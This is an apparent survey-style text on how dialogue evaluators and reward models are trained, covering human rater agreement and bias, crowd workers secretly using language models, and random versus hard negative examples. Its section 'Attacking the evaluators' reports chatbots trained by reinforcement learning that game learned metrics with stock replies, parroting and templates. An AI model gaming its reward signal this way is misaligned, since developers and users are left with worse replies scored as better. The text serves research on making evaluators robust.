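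### How much of the conversation raters see

Showing raters less of the conversation saves reading time but changes the labels. Siro and colleagues tested this with 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. Three crowd workers judged each recommendation under several conditions. Some judged whether the film was relevant to the request. Others also saw the user's next message and rated how useful the reply was on a three-point scale.

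| Earlier conversation shown | Kappa for relevance | Kappa for usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Three messages | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Seven messages | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Only the user's request | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Workers agreed more about relevance when they saw more of the conversation, but they agreed less about usefulness with seven messages than with three. Siro and colleagues suggest that this was because the user's next message sometimes conflicted with the earlier conversation. For example, a user might express interest in a film they had previously said they had seen. The study used only 40 conversations, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

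In the last condition, a program found the user's original request for a film by searching for phrases such as "looking for", then showed that request to raters. This produced the highest agreement on both questions and gave raters much less to read. It probably worked because users in this dataset tend to want the same kind of film throughout. In a conversation that moves from one subject to another, the opening request would soon be out of date. GPT-4 summaries of the conversation produced lower agreement, with kappas of 0.60 for relevance and 0.63 for usefulness.

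Workers can agree with each other and still be wrong. Those who saw none of the earlier conversation gave higher ratings, perhaps because they had no evidence against the recommendation. They agreed with each other on usefulness (kappa 0.64), but their usefulness labels matched those of workers who saw seven messages in only 15% of cases. Their relevance labels matched in 61%. An evaluator trained on such labels would learn to give high scores to replies that sound plausible on their own, even if they repeat a suggestion or ignore something the user said earlier.

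### Errors that more raters do not remove

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that raters make independent errors, so it does not account for biases that raters share. Hosking and colleagues found such a bias in how people judge confident writing.

Hosking and colleagues used language models to write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowd workers rated the overall quality of each text from 1 to 5. Another group marked whether it contained each of ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition or a refusal to answer. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the quality score. Refusals lowered it by far the most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the information in the request lowered it much less.

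One reason may be that factual errors are hard to spot. On a measure of agreement similar to kappa, workers reached 0.94 for refusals but only 0.64 for factual errors. Refusals are easy to recognise, but checking a fact takes effort that people paid by the task have little incentive to make.

Workers also let their general impression of a text affect their judgement of its details. Some texts in the study answered a different request from the one shown. Workers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but also as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts independently of the request.

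In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told the language models to write in either an authoritative and persuasive way or a cautious and uncertain one. They checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error to estimate the true number of errors. The crowd workers missed some factual errors overall, and missed more in the assertive texts.

The crowd workers even got the effect of caution backwards. They found more factual errors in the cautious texts than in texts written under normal instructions, while the researchers found fewer. The researchers knew the hypothesis and were not neutral, but factual errors are easier to settle than matters of taste.

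Across all the texts, overall quality scores correlated at 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complex language. These correlations alone don't prove a bias, because good answers may well be more assertive. But together with the experiment, they suggest that a reward model trained on such scores would learn to reward confidence beyond what accuracy justifies. To prevent this, a developer would have to ask raters about factual accuracy separately and give them the time and tools to check it.

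### Paying for people and getting a language model

Crowd workers can now ask a language model to do their work. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) measured how common this is by running the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025. Xu and Malkin recorded what participants typed, copied and pasted. They suspected participants of using a language model if they copied survey text and pasted in a passage from elsewhere, pasted something for every open question, or admitted to using one.

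By this test, 8% of the 50 participants on Prolific had used a language model, compared with 84% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk. Everyone in both groups had an approval rate above 98% for earlier work, so a good record did little to rule out language model use. No participants on Prolific had closely related internet addresses, but 41% of those on Mechanical Turk did, which suggests that some of them were working together or were the same person.

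Xu and Malkin could not confirm their suspicions, and they could have wrongly suspected people who prefer to write answers in a separate program. But this habit can't explain a tenfold difference between two sites running the same survey.

The figures come from written answers, so they do not show how often people use language models for ratings. Clicking on the better of two replies takes less effort than writing a paragraph, but a worker might still have a model choose to avoid reading two long replies. Some workers may also click without reading. In the survey's multiple-choice section, 67% of the suspected participants got an easy reading question right, compared with 91% of the others. The popular language models that Xu and Malkin tried all answered it correctly, so the suspected participants who got it wrong had probably neither read the question nor asked a model.

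Careless clicking adds random noise, which extra raters reduce, but raters who copy a model's verdicts can outvote those who did the work. Suppose three raters judge each pair by majority vote, and some of them copy the same model. If 8% of raters copy, at least two of the three do so in only 2% of pairs. If 30% copy, that happens in 22% of pairs, and if 84% copy, in 93%. When it happens, the developer has paid human rates for a model's verdict, which is available for about a cent per pair.

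*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of researchers conducted between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed signs of language model use in their data, including 60% of those with more than five years' experience. The true share with affected data is probably higher, since some researchers would not have looked for these signs.

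Simple attempts to stop participants from using AI have had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked a new group of 50 people on Prolific not to use it, they found no suspected cases. They had found only four without the request, so the difference could be due to chance. On Mechanical Turk, they blocked copying and pasting, but they estimate that at least 27% of participants may have used a model anyway, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that called for an explanation.

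Cheating is harder to detect in ratings than in written answers because ratings have no style to examine. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose comparing workers' answers with one another. The developer first has a language model label some of the same items. A worker who reads the items should agree with other workers more often than the model's labels alone would predict, so one who does not has probably added nothing. They found that the method could detect low-effort cheating in real crowdsourced datasets.

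Some projects show annotators a model's suggested labels to try to save time. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations of subjective material. The suggestions made annotators more confident but no faster, and their labels moved towards the model's. When the researchers tested the model against these labels, its F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1, rose by up to 0.56 for some labels. A dialogue evaluator built on the same model and tested against such labels would also look much better than it is.

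### Who does the rating, and on what terms

Published pay rates for crowd work cluster around $15 an hour.

| Project | Site | Pay | Approximate hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | Mechanical Turk | $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations | $15 or more |
| Ganguli and colleagues | Upwork | By the hour | $20 |
| Siro and colleagues | Mechanical Turk | $0.40 per rating | $14 |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific and Mechanical Turk | $1.25 for a five-minute survey | $15 |

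Most of this work is paid per task, so hourly pay depends on how accurately the employer estimates the time needed. Xu and Malkin's unsuspected participants took a median of just over six minutes on a survey estimated at five, which lowered their pay to about $12 an hour.

Employers can also reject finished work, which costs the worker that payment and can count against them for later jobs. Siro and colleagues admitted only people with a score of at least 97% over 5,000 earlier tasks, and Hosking and colleagues required 100%. With a 100% requirement, a single unfair rejection can exclude someone from future work.

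Suspicion of AI use makes such rejections more likely. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 researchers had noticed signs of language model use. Of these, 39% rejected submissions, 39% blocked workers and 16% withheld payment. The most common signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 64%.

Neither sign is dependable. In Xu and Malkin's study, the suspected participants took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes, although the difference was not statistically significant. Two people who read the answers accepted 11 participants who had been flagged based on copying, pasting and self-reports, and suspected 6 who had been cleared on the same evidence. Xu and Malkin paid everyone regardless of suspicion, which protects honest workers but means the developer also pays for bad labels.

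The work also tends to be concentrated among a few people. About 50 of the roughly 300 red teamers made about 80% of the attacks, and some of them used templates, asking for an insulting word for one group after another. Templates are a sensible way to earn more per hour, but they make a dataset less varied than you would expect from its size. When a few people do most of the work, a reward model trained on the choices of hundreds of workers may mainly reflect the judgement of a few dozen.

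Developers can avoid some of these problems by hiring a smaller group and getting to know them. For the 1,000 conversations that needed careful review, Ganguli and colleagues used only workers from Upwork, paid them at least $20 an hour and kept in touch through a shared chat where the workers could ask questions. Skywork also used a small group of trained annotators.

Difficult material also requires more specialised raters. Ganguli and colleagues were unsure whether their crowd workers knew enough chemistry to judge whether a reply about making drugs was dangerous. Liu and colleagues found pairs that only specialists could judge, and used language models with search tools to avoid paying for experts.

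If an expert earns $60 an hour and needs ten minutes to check a technical answer, the formula gives a cost of $10 per judgement, which is 40 times the price in the first example. Three such judgements for each of 100,000 pairs would cost $3 million before fees.

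## Random negatives: replies borrowed from other conversations

Tao and colleagues trained RUBER on 1,449,218 examples without paying for labels. They took messages and replies from Douban, a Chinese forum, and used a program to create the random negatives by pairing messages with replies from other conversations. At 25 cents per judgement, human labels would have cost about $360,000. Many later evaluators use the same method but change the model or the way they choose negatives.

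### How RUBER works

RUBER blends two scores for a candidate reply. One comes from a neural network trained on random negatives. The network turns the user's message and the reply into one vector each and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how well they go together.

Suppose someone asked "How was the film?" and the real reply was "A bit long, but the ending was great." The program might borrow "Take the second left after the bank" as the negative. Training then minimises a hinge loss:

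loss = max(0, m − s₊ + s₋)

Here s₊ is the score of the real reply, s₋ is the score of the borrowed one, and *m* is the margin, or the lead that the real reply should have. Take a margin of 0.5:

- With scores of 0.8 and 0.2, the lead is 0.6 and the loss is max(0, −0.1) = 0. The network does not change, so a negative this easy teaches it nothing.
- With scores of 0.8 and 0.7, the loss is 0.5 − 0.8 + 0.7 = 0.4. Training raises the score of the real reply and lowers the score of the borrowed one.

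The hinge loss therefore concentrates training on close cases, and false negatives tend to be among them. If the borrowed reply is "I haven't seen it yet", the network may well score it 0.7, and the loss of 0.4 then pushes down the score of a good answer.

RUBER's other score needs no training on conversations. It measures how similar the candidate is to the reference reply, using vectors that represent word meanings, so "film" and "movie" count as close. Tao and colleagues rescaled both scores to a range of 0 to 1 and tried several ways of combining them.

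They tested RUBER on two chatbots, one that retrieved existing replies and one that generated new ones. The table shows Pearson correlations with the nine volunteers' ratings.

| Score | Retrieved replies | Generated replies |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Similarity to the reference | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Neural network | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Higher of the two scores | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Lower of the two scores | 0.44 | 0.45 |
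| Average of the two scores | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Agreement between volunteers, on average | 0.49 | 0.47 |

The network trained on random negatives did most of the work. Adding the reference raised the correlation by only 0.03 or 0.04.

Tao and colleagues describe these results as near-human. Whether they are depends on the human scores used for comparison, which the paper does not specify. If RUBER was compared with individual volunteers, it did almost as well as another volunteer would. If it was compared with the average of all nine, the fair benchmark is one volunteer's correlation with the average of the other eight. With pairwise correlations of 0.48, that benchmark would be about 0.65, well above RUBER's result.

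RUBER's correlation of 0.45 and ADEM's 0.436 come from tests on different replies, so they are not evidence that free labels are as good as paid ones. RUBER scored Chinese forum replies that volunteers had rated from 0 to 2, while ADEM scored English Twitter replies that crowd workers had rated from 1 to 5. The chatbots were also different, and ADEM's figure covers four sources of replies together, including people. That wider range of quality makes a high correlation easier to reach. Ranking the two evaluators would require testing both on the same replies.

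### The draw affects what the evaluator learns

A program that borrows replies at random picks common ones more often than rare ones. Nugmanova, Smirnov and colleagues (2018) considered this a weakness in *Strategy of the Negative Sampling for Training Retrieval-Based Dialogue Systems*. They worked with 25,000 Russian conversations from a web portal's technical support, where greetings, "yes" and requests to wait came up constantly. Their systems choose an existing reply to send, but these systems learn from random negatives much as an evaluator does. One remedy the researchers tried was uniform sampling, which gives rare replies the same chance as common ones.

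Drawing negatives evenly from a list of distinct replies removes the penalty on generic replies. Under cross-entropy, the ideal score is still *a* / (*a* + *b*), where *a* is how often the reply follows this conversation, but *b* is now how often the program draws it as a negative. Suppose "Yes" makes up 5% of replies both after this conversation and overall. If the program draws replies at their natural frequency, "Yes" has an ideal score of 0.5. If it draws evenly from 10,000 distinct replies, "Yes" is the negative only 0.01% of the time, and its ideal score rises to 0.998.

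Human assessors judged the top three replies to each of 400 questions. Two systems that looked up the most similar earlier conversation gave at least one correct reply to 42% and 40% of questions after ordinary random sampling. With the altered draws, the first system scored 45–46% and the second 41–48%. The system that ranked replies directly, which is closest to a dialogue evaluator, fell from 24% to 20–23%. Most of these differences are small for a sample of 400 questions.

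The automatic test, in which each model had to pick the real reply out of ten, was less informative because a test built from random negatives favours the model trained on the same kind. When the nine wrong replies came from the natural distribution, the model trained on that distribution scored 57% and the other 45%. When they came from the uniform distribution, the model trained on the uniform one scored 69% and the other 61%. Comparing the methods therefore required human judges.

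### USR: several scorers

*USR* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) uses several scorers, all based on RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on a large amount of English text. One scorer measures fluency by hiding each word of the reply in turn and checking how well RoBERTa predicts it from everything else. Two more learn to tell real replies from random ones. One of these receives the conversation and a fact that the reply is supposed to use, and the other receives only the fact.

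USR uses a regression to combine its scorers' results into an overall score. Mehri and Eskenazi fitted the regression's weights to human ratings, so USR uses some human labels, although none of its scorers was trained on them.

USR was tested on two collections. In Topical-Chat, people discuss interesting facts, and in PersonaChat, two strangers with assigned personalities get to know each other. Dialogue researchers rated replies on several qualities, so we can see which of these a scorer learns to judge from the real-or-random label. These are the Spearman correlations on PersonaChat for the scorer that sees the conversation.

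| Quality | Scorer and human ratings | Between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the assigned facts | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Follows from the conversation | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Interesting | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Natural | 0.23 | 0.48 |

The scorer agreed with annotators almost as well as they agreed with each other on whether a reply followed from the conversation, but only about half as well on naturalness. It had learned to judge topical fit more than reply quality.

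The pattern was different on Topical-Chat, where the correlations were 0.49 for interest and 0.37 for following from the conversation. Mehri and Eskenazi had expected the label to give some indication of interest, because it favours specific replies over generic ones. When people are swapping facts, specific replies are probably also the interesting ones.

USR's overall score correlated with overall quality at 0.42 and 0.47. Mehri and Eskenazi recommend using it alongside human evaluation to tune a chatbot during development, but advise against using it to claim that one system is better than another.

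### MAUDE: more kinds of negatives

ADEM gave reversed sentences the same average score as the originals, and an evaluator trained only on fluent negatives could easily have the same fault. Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning an Unreferenced Metric for Online Dialogue Evaluation*, addressed this with MAUDE, which uses contrastive training to distinguish a real reply from a variety of false ones. Some false replies come from other conversations, either as written, paraphrased or generated by a chatbot. Others are copies of the real reply with words shuffled, dropped or repeated. Paraphrases of the real reply count as good, so that the model does not simply memorise its wording.

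Sinha and colleagues then measured how far MAUDE's score fell, on a scale from 0 to 1, when they replaced the real reply:

- with a copy that repeated words, by 0.87
- with a copy in shuffled order, by 0.73
- with a copy that was missing words, by 0.30
- with a reply from another conversation, by 0.29
- with a paraphrase, by 0.07

MAUDE detected garbled text well and penalised paraphrases only lightly, but it lowered the score of a reply from an unrelated conversation by less than a third of the scale. A repeated word is much easier to detect than a fluent sentence that does not fit the conversation.

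The comparison with human ratings used an existing set of PersonaChat conversations that users had rated on eight qualities. MAUDE's average correlation with those ratings was 0.24, against 0.20 for the neural part of RUBER with the same training. MAUDE's correlation varied widely between qualities, at 0.73 for how inquisitive the chatbot was, 0.21 for whether it made sense and 0.11 for whether it listened. Strangers getting acquainted ask a lot of questions, so MAUDE may have learned that a question is usually a safe reply.

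### PONE: closer negatives and extra positives

*PONE* (Lan, Mao and colleagues, 2020) shows with examples that random negatives are mostly too easy to tell from real replies. In one example, the real reply is "Weather reports say it is going to rain for a week," and the random negative is "It has been conquered by many people in history." Hardly any model would confuse the two. PONE's sampler instead chose "It may rain again later today."

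The sampler draws candidates at random and measures how similar each is to the real reply. It then picks one with a probability proportional to e^(similarity/*t*), where *t* controls how strongly the sampler favours similar candidates. With *t* = 0.1, a candidate with a similarity of 0.9 is about 20 times (e³) as likely to be chosen as one with a similarity of 0.6.

Close negatives are risky because they may be good replies. "It may rain again later today" could plausibly also answer the message that prompted the weather forecast. *Sparse and Dense Approaches for the Full-rank Retrieval of Responses for Dialogues* (2022) reports a hand check of 270 negatives across three datasets. None of the 90 random negatives was an acceptable reply, compared with 6 of the 90 found by keyword search and 30 of the 90 found by neural search.

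PONE also adds positive examples. Lan and colleagues use a chatbot to generate five more replies to each message and initially label them all as good. Many are not, so the researchers train the evaluator, use it to relabel the generated replies, and repeat both steps until the labels stop changing.

In four tests on short exchanges, PONE's correlation with human ratings was on average 0.13 higher than that of BERT-RUBER, a version of RUBER built on the pretrained language model BERT. The paper's "13.18%" refers to this difference. In partial versions of PONE, closer negatives alone raised the Pearson correlation by an average of 0.06, and extra positives alone by 0.11. Extra positives plausibly help because a message has many good replies and the data contain only one. Each test used only 100 replies, so the split between the two gains is approximate.

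### SelF-Eval: degrees of damage

A real-or-random label has only two values. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2022), in *SelF-Eval*, produced graded labels for whole conversations by replacing some of the turns with random ones:

score = (n − i) / n

Here *n* is the number of rounds in the conversation and *i* is the number of replacements. A six-round conversation with two replacements scores 4/6, or 0.67, and an intact conversation scores 1.

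Ma and colleagues acknowledge that quality need not fall in proportion to the number of replaced turns. Three misplaced turns may already ruin a six-round conversation, so a fourth does no further harm. The formula also gives a misplaced greeting the same weight as a misplaced answer, and it gives a two-round conversation with one replacement the same score, 0.5, as a four-round conversation with two.

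SelF-Eval distinguished conversations with no replaced replies, one, and more than one with 93% accuracy, but it was much worse at predicting human ratings. On DSTC9, a collection of 2,200 conversations between real users and chatbots, its Spearman correlation with the ratings was 0.17, compared with 0.10 and 0.12 for the two other methods tested. The low correlation is partly because these conversations were much longer than those in its training data. But few chatbots fail by inserting a line from an unrelated conversation, so the ability to spot such lines is of limited use.

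On a different dataset, which has separate ratings for each quality, the correlation for single replies was 0.28 for relevance and 0.04 for fluency. The swapped-in sentences are fluent, so they give a model no examples of bad writing. For whole conversations, SelF-Eval reached a correlation of 0.44 for both coherence and overall quality.

### What happens on other people's data

Each of these evaluators did well in its developers' own tests. *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021) directly compares 23 evaluators on 10 datasets. The table gives Pearson correlations for single replies. All the evaluators except ADEM learned from random negatives.

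| Evaluator | Training conversations | Topical-Chat | PersonaChat | ConvAI2 | DailyDialog | Empathetic Dialogues | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADEM | Twitter, Ubuntu help | −0.06 | −0.14 | −0.06 | 0.06 | −0.04 | 0.15 |
| RUBER | DailyDialog | 0.25 | 0.13 | −0.03 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.11 |
| PONE | DailyDialog | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| MAUDE | PersonaChat | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.35 | −0.04 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
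| USR | Topical-Chat | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

Yeh and colleagues conclude that most evaluators do best on the data their developers tested them on. MAUDE is the clearest case. It reached 0.35 on PersonaChat and its derivative ConvAI2, but was close to zero on three of the other four datasets. ADEM, which was trained on paid ratings of Twitter replies, did best on Twitter and was useless elsewhere. Neither ADEM nor RUBER came close to its published figure.

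Matching the training data doesn't fully explain the scores, because PONE was trained on DailyDialog and got its lowest score there. That dataset seems to be hard for evaluators in general, since the best score on it was only 0.34. Yeh and colleagues also note that developers may design and tune an evaluator around the data they plan to test it on. PONE's lead over BERT-RUBER was 0.13 in its developers' tests but averages about 0.02 across these six datasets.

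The quality of the chatbot also matters. On replies from Meena, a strong Google chatbot of 2020, and Mitsuku, a prize-winning one, the correlation was 0.11 for USR and 0.02 for MAUDE. Random negatives train an evaluator to notice irrelevant replies, which better chatbots seldom give. This limitation has probably become more serious. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025) describes a recent competition for dialogue evaluators that used conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar systems, and asked for scores on up to ten qualities.

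Trained evaluators still lose accuracy on new data. *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* (2025) describes one team's work in that competition. The team's trained models did well on the validation data but worse on unseen conversations.

### Attacking the evaluators

A correlation shows how well an evaluator scores the replies that chatbots ordinarily produce. A reward model must also reliably score replies that another model has optimised to get high scores. Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) tested evaluators on such replies in *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*.

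They attacked six scores. Three came from USR: the scorer that separates real from random replies, the fluency scorer and the combination of the two. The others were MAUDE, an evaluator called ATT from work on an automatic Turing test, and the likelihood that the language model of the chatbot Blenderbot assigns to a reply.

For each score, Deriu and colleagues further trained a copy of Blenderbot by reinforcement learning. The chatbot wrote a reply, the evaluator scored it, and the training made high-scoring replies more likely. Each run took 7,500 updates. They repeated each experiment ten times on each of three collections of conversations and kept the run with the highest score.

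None of the 18 combinations of score and collection produced a better chatbot. In 13 of them, Blenderbot ended up giving one stock reply whatever the user said. In three, it parroted the conversation with small changes, and in two it filled a template with words from the conversation. Deriu and colleagues also tried simply copying the conversation as the reply, with no training at all. These are the average scores on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations:

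| Score under attack | Human replies | Plain copying | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| USR, real or random | 0.928 | 0.998 | 0.998 (parroting) |
| USR, fluency | 0.409 | 0.811 | 0.505 (stock reply) |
| USR, combined | 7.904 | 9.429 | 7.091 (template) |
| ATT | 0.0006 | 0.0002 | 0.435 (stock reply) |
| MAUDE | 0.898 | 0.921 | 0.985 (stock reply) |
| Blenderbot likelihood | 0.183 | 0.233 | 0.239 (stock reply) |

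Across the three collections, the trained tricks scored higher than human replies in 15 of the 18 cases. Plain copying scored higher than human replies in 12, including all three cases for USR's combined score. Only ATT consistently gave lower scores to copies, but it gave its highest scores to strings of exclamation marks and swear words.

The stock reply for MAUDE on DailyDialog was "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?" In one test, MAUDE scored it 0.99 as a response to an exchange about whether a Mr Zhang had heard back from his superior. The winning reply on PersonaChat also consisted of questions, which fits the high correlation between MAUDE's scores and inquisitiveness.

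USR's real-or-random scorer failed despite doing well on the usual test. Deriu and colleagues had crowd workers rate ordinary replies from several chatbots and from people, and its scores' correlations with those ratings were between 0.52 and 0.61. It also gave a weak chatbot's DailyDialog replies an average score of 0.31, compared with 0.93 for human replies. Neither result involved replies that repeated the conversation.

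The borrowed replies used as negative examples seldom share much vocabulary or subject matter with the conversation, so an evaluator can separate real replies from random ones largely by checking for overlap. Copying works because a copied reply overlaps completely. The fluency scorer has a related weakness, since every word it hides in a copied reply also appears in the conversation.

The stock replies score high for a different reason. Under the formula *a* / (*a* + *b*), a reply that suits every conversation equally should get 0.5, but the formula applies only to replies that occur in the training data. Probably nobody in PersonaChat wrote "What kind of music do you listen to as a music lover", so training included no examples of it that would lower its score. A reply built around that question averaged 0.977 on USR's real-or-random scorer.

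Developers can add each trick to the training data as a new kind of negative, but reinforcement learning then searches for another. MAUDE's training already included negatives with shuffled and repeated words, yet the attack still earned high scores with fluent sentences. Negatives that share the conversation's topic would at least make overlap between the reply and the conversation a less reliable cue. *Pneg* (2022), which generates such replies with a language model, suggests that training on them makes models rely less on surface similarity.

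## Hard negatives: written by people or generated by a model

A hard negative is a bad reply that shares words or a topic with the conversation, so an evaluator cannot reject it just by checking for overlap. People can write these replies, or programs can produce them by corrupting existing replies or prompting a language model. Whether programs can replace people depends on the task, which may be writing bad replies, rating real ones or providing the ratings used to test an evaluator.

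### How people wrote 57,000 bad replies

Sai and colleagues built their dataset, DailyDialog++, from an existing collection of 13,000 everyday conversations. They removed duplicates and cut the longer conversations into pieces, which gave 19,071 conversations. One group of annotators wrote five good replies for each conversation, and a second group checked and corrected them.

For 11,429 of the conversations, annotators also wrote five hard negatives. Each reply used words from the conversation, or closely related words, but did not fit. Two other people then removed or rewrote borderline replies, and a fourth person confirmed that the results were irrelevant, grammatical and suitably misleading.

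In the conversation about push-ups, one speaker boasts that 30 a minute would be a piece of cake, and the other doubts it. One good reply is "Start your timer, here we go." One hard negative, "Would you like to eat a piece of cake before gym?", uses the idiom in its literal sense. Another, "Are you asking me to do 40 squats?", is harder to rule out, since the boaster might say it as a joke.

The hard negatives average 13.8 words, while the good replies average 10.1. An evaluator could identify some of the hard negatives by learning that long replies tend to be bad, which is no use outside this dataset.

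Sai and colleagues also drew five random negatives for each conversation, avoiding short replies that might fit any conversation. Annotators checked 500 of these negatives and confirmed 95% as irrelevant; the other 5% were false negatives.

### What an evaluator learns from them

Sai and colleagues used the dataset to train DEB, an evaluator based on BERT. They first trained it on hundreds of millions of Reddit exchanges, with a random negative for every real reply, and then on DailyDialog++. The table shows how often DEB and RUBER-Large, an enlarged version of RUBER, correctly classified replies as good or bad. Half of the test replies were good, so guessing would score 50%.

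| Evaluator | Negatives in DailyDialog++ training | Good vs random | Good vs hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEB | Random | 88.29% | 66.75% |
| DEB | Hard | 86.24% | 82.04% |
| DEB | Both | 88.67% | 92.65% |
| RUBER-Large | Random | 82.35% | 68.94% |
| RUBER-Large | Hard | 63.99% | 90.49% |
| RUBER-Large | Both | 79.91% | 86.54% |

Training on random negatives alone left both evaluators weak against hard ones. When RUBER-Large was trained on hard negatives alone, it became very good at spotting them but lost much of its ability to reject plainly off-topic replies, even though its earlier training on Reddit had included plenty of those. DEB did best when trained on both kinds of negatives.

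When Sai and colleagues added hard negatives for just 100 conversations, about 500 replies, to DEB's random negatives, the share of hard negatives it rejected rose from 45.6% to 70.85%. The 66.75% in the table is the average of the original 45.6% and the 87.9% of good replies that DEB accepted. After the additions, this average would be at most 79%, because DEB also began to reject slightly more good replies.

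DEB's internal vectors help explain why it misclassified hard negatives. Sai and colleagues measured how closely the vectors for a set of replies point in the same direction, with 1 meaning identical directions. Before training on DailyDialog++, good replies mixed with random negatives scored 0.59, but good replies mixed with hard negatives scored 0.74, so DEB represented many hard negatives much like good replies. After training, the mixture with random negatives scored 0.37 and the mixture with hard negatives scored 0.35, while good replies alone stayed close together at 0.86.

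The written hard negatives don't cover other kinds of bad reply. When Sai and colleagues reversed the word order of good replies, DEB trained on random negatives still accepted 60% of them. There is little reason to expect the written hard negatives to fix this, because they are grammatical.

### Corrupting replies automatically

Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation*, tried to produce hard negatives without human writers. They first examined misleading replies from chatbots, retrieval systems and DailyDialog++, and found seven kinds of error. A reply may name the wrong person or time, contradict the conversation, fail to address the last message, use the wrong tone or be badly written. It may also be something the other speaker would say, as when a job applicant, asked what salary they expect, answers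 "If you work overtime, I will pay you extra salary."

Their first method, mask-and-fill, has three steps:

1. A program takes a good reply, a line from the conversation or an existing reply that keyword search has found.
2. It blanks out at least two stretches of words.
3. A language model fills the blanks. It learned to do this with the right conversation in view, but now it sees a random one.

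For a question about a hotel stay, the program blanked out parts of a sentence about enjoying the visit, and the model turned it into "I enjoyed at lot at the marriage." As intended, the result is roughly on topic but has the wrong content. It is also ungrammatical, so Gupta and colleagues generate up to four versions and use another model to pick the most fluent.

The second method is keyword-guided generation, which produces a whole new reply. Gupta and colleagues trained the language model GPT-2 to write a reply from a conversation and a few keywords. To get a hard negative, they gave it keywords from the right conversation but the text of a random one. In one conversation, a speaker asks how long it took someone to get a license. Given the word "license" and an unrelated exchange about visiting a park, the model wrote "We will bring our license and documents." A variant called Key-sem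 replaces about half the keywords with related words, such as "holidays" for "christmas".

Filling a blank can accidentally produce a good reply. To reduce this risk, mask-and-fill never restores the original words and makes the ten words most similar to them 100 times less likely. It also discards any result that differs from the original by fewer than two content words.

Gupta and colleagues trained BERT evaluators on five random negatives per conversation plus five from each method. They tested the evaluators on DailyDialog++ and on 1,500 human ratings of replies, most of which were written by chatbots.

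| Added negatives | Accuracy, hard test | Accuracy, random test | Pearson correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.82% | 89.34% | 0.296 |
| Keyword search | 84.42% | 87.68% | 0.310 |
| Rule-based edits | 77.23% | 88.60% | 0.324 |
| Mask-and-fill | 87.45% | 88.32% | 0.338 |
| Key-sem | 87.02% | 89.31% | 0.382 |
| Written by people | 91.22% | 88.04% | 0.348 |

The written negatives did best on the hard test, as expected, since the same project produced the test in the same way. On the human ratings, Key-sem's correlation was 0.034 higher than that of the written negatives. This lead is not decisive, because the standard error of a single correlation of this size is about 0.02, but the written negatives clearly lost their advantage.

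Rule-based edits, which swap names, pronouns and numbers or insert a "not", did not improve accuracy on the hard test. But they improved the correlation with ratings more than keyword search did, probably because chatbots of the time often contradicted themselves or got a detail wrong. Gupta and colleagues suggest that people find it difficult to imitate the mistakes machines make.

No kind of negative helped with indirect answers. All the evaluators tended to give low scores to valid replies such as "It is supposed to rain this week" in answer to "Will you join us for the concert?"

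### Asking a language model for bad replies

*Pneg* describes a simpler procedure. GPT-3 is given two conversations from DailyDialog++, each with its five hard negatives written by people, then a new conversation and an instruction to write five "irrelevant" replies that contain keywords from the new conversation. When the prompt used "negative" instead of "irrelevant", GPT-3 wrote emotionally negative replies.

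Each set of five replies cost about 3 cents and took about four seconds. The researchers put this at a tenth of the cost of human writers, which implies about 30 cents per conversation. At $15 an hour, 30 cents pays for 72 seconds of work. Most people couldn't even type five 14-word replies in that time, so the saving at that rate of pay would be larger than the researchers' figure.

The cheaper replies contain more labelling mistakes. Human judges examined 500 negatives from each of three sources.

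| Source | Plainly irrelevant | Hard | Acceptable (false negative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask-and-fill | 56.6% | 41.0% | 2.4% |
| Pneg | 43.6% | 52.2% | 4.2% |
| Written by people | 47.4% | 51.2% | 1.4% |

GPT-3 produced as many truly hard negatives as people did, but three times as many false negatives, which are acceptable replies that were meant to be irrelevant. The paper's demonstration may include one. Someone who has been told to prepare for a job interview asks how, and one of GPT-3's replies is "To be honest man, I don't know what to say", which is unhelpful but acceptable.

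The damage depends on how many negatives an evaluator sees for each good reply. Let *f* be the share of negatives that are in fact acceptable, and *k* the number of negatives per good reply. If the evaluator can't tell the false negatives from other good replies, the score that minimises cross-entropy for a good reply is

score = 1 / (1 + *kf*)

If 4.2% of the negatives are acceptable replies, as in Pneg, an evaluator trained with one negative per good reply should give a good reply 0.96, and one trained with five should give it 0.83. If neural search supplies the negatives and a third of them are acceptable, as in the hand check of 90 such replies, training with five per good reply lowers the score to 0.38, and the evaluator would reject good replies. Giving each good reply five times the weight in training raises the 0.83 to 0.96, but the 0.38 only to 0.75.

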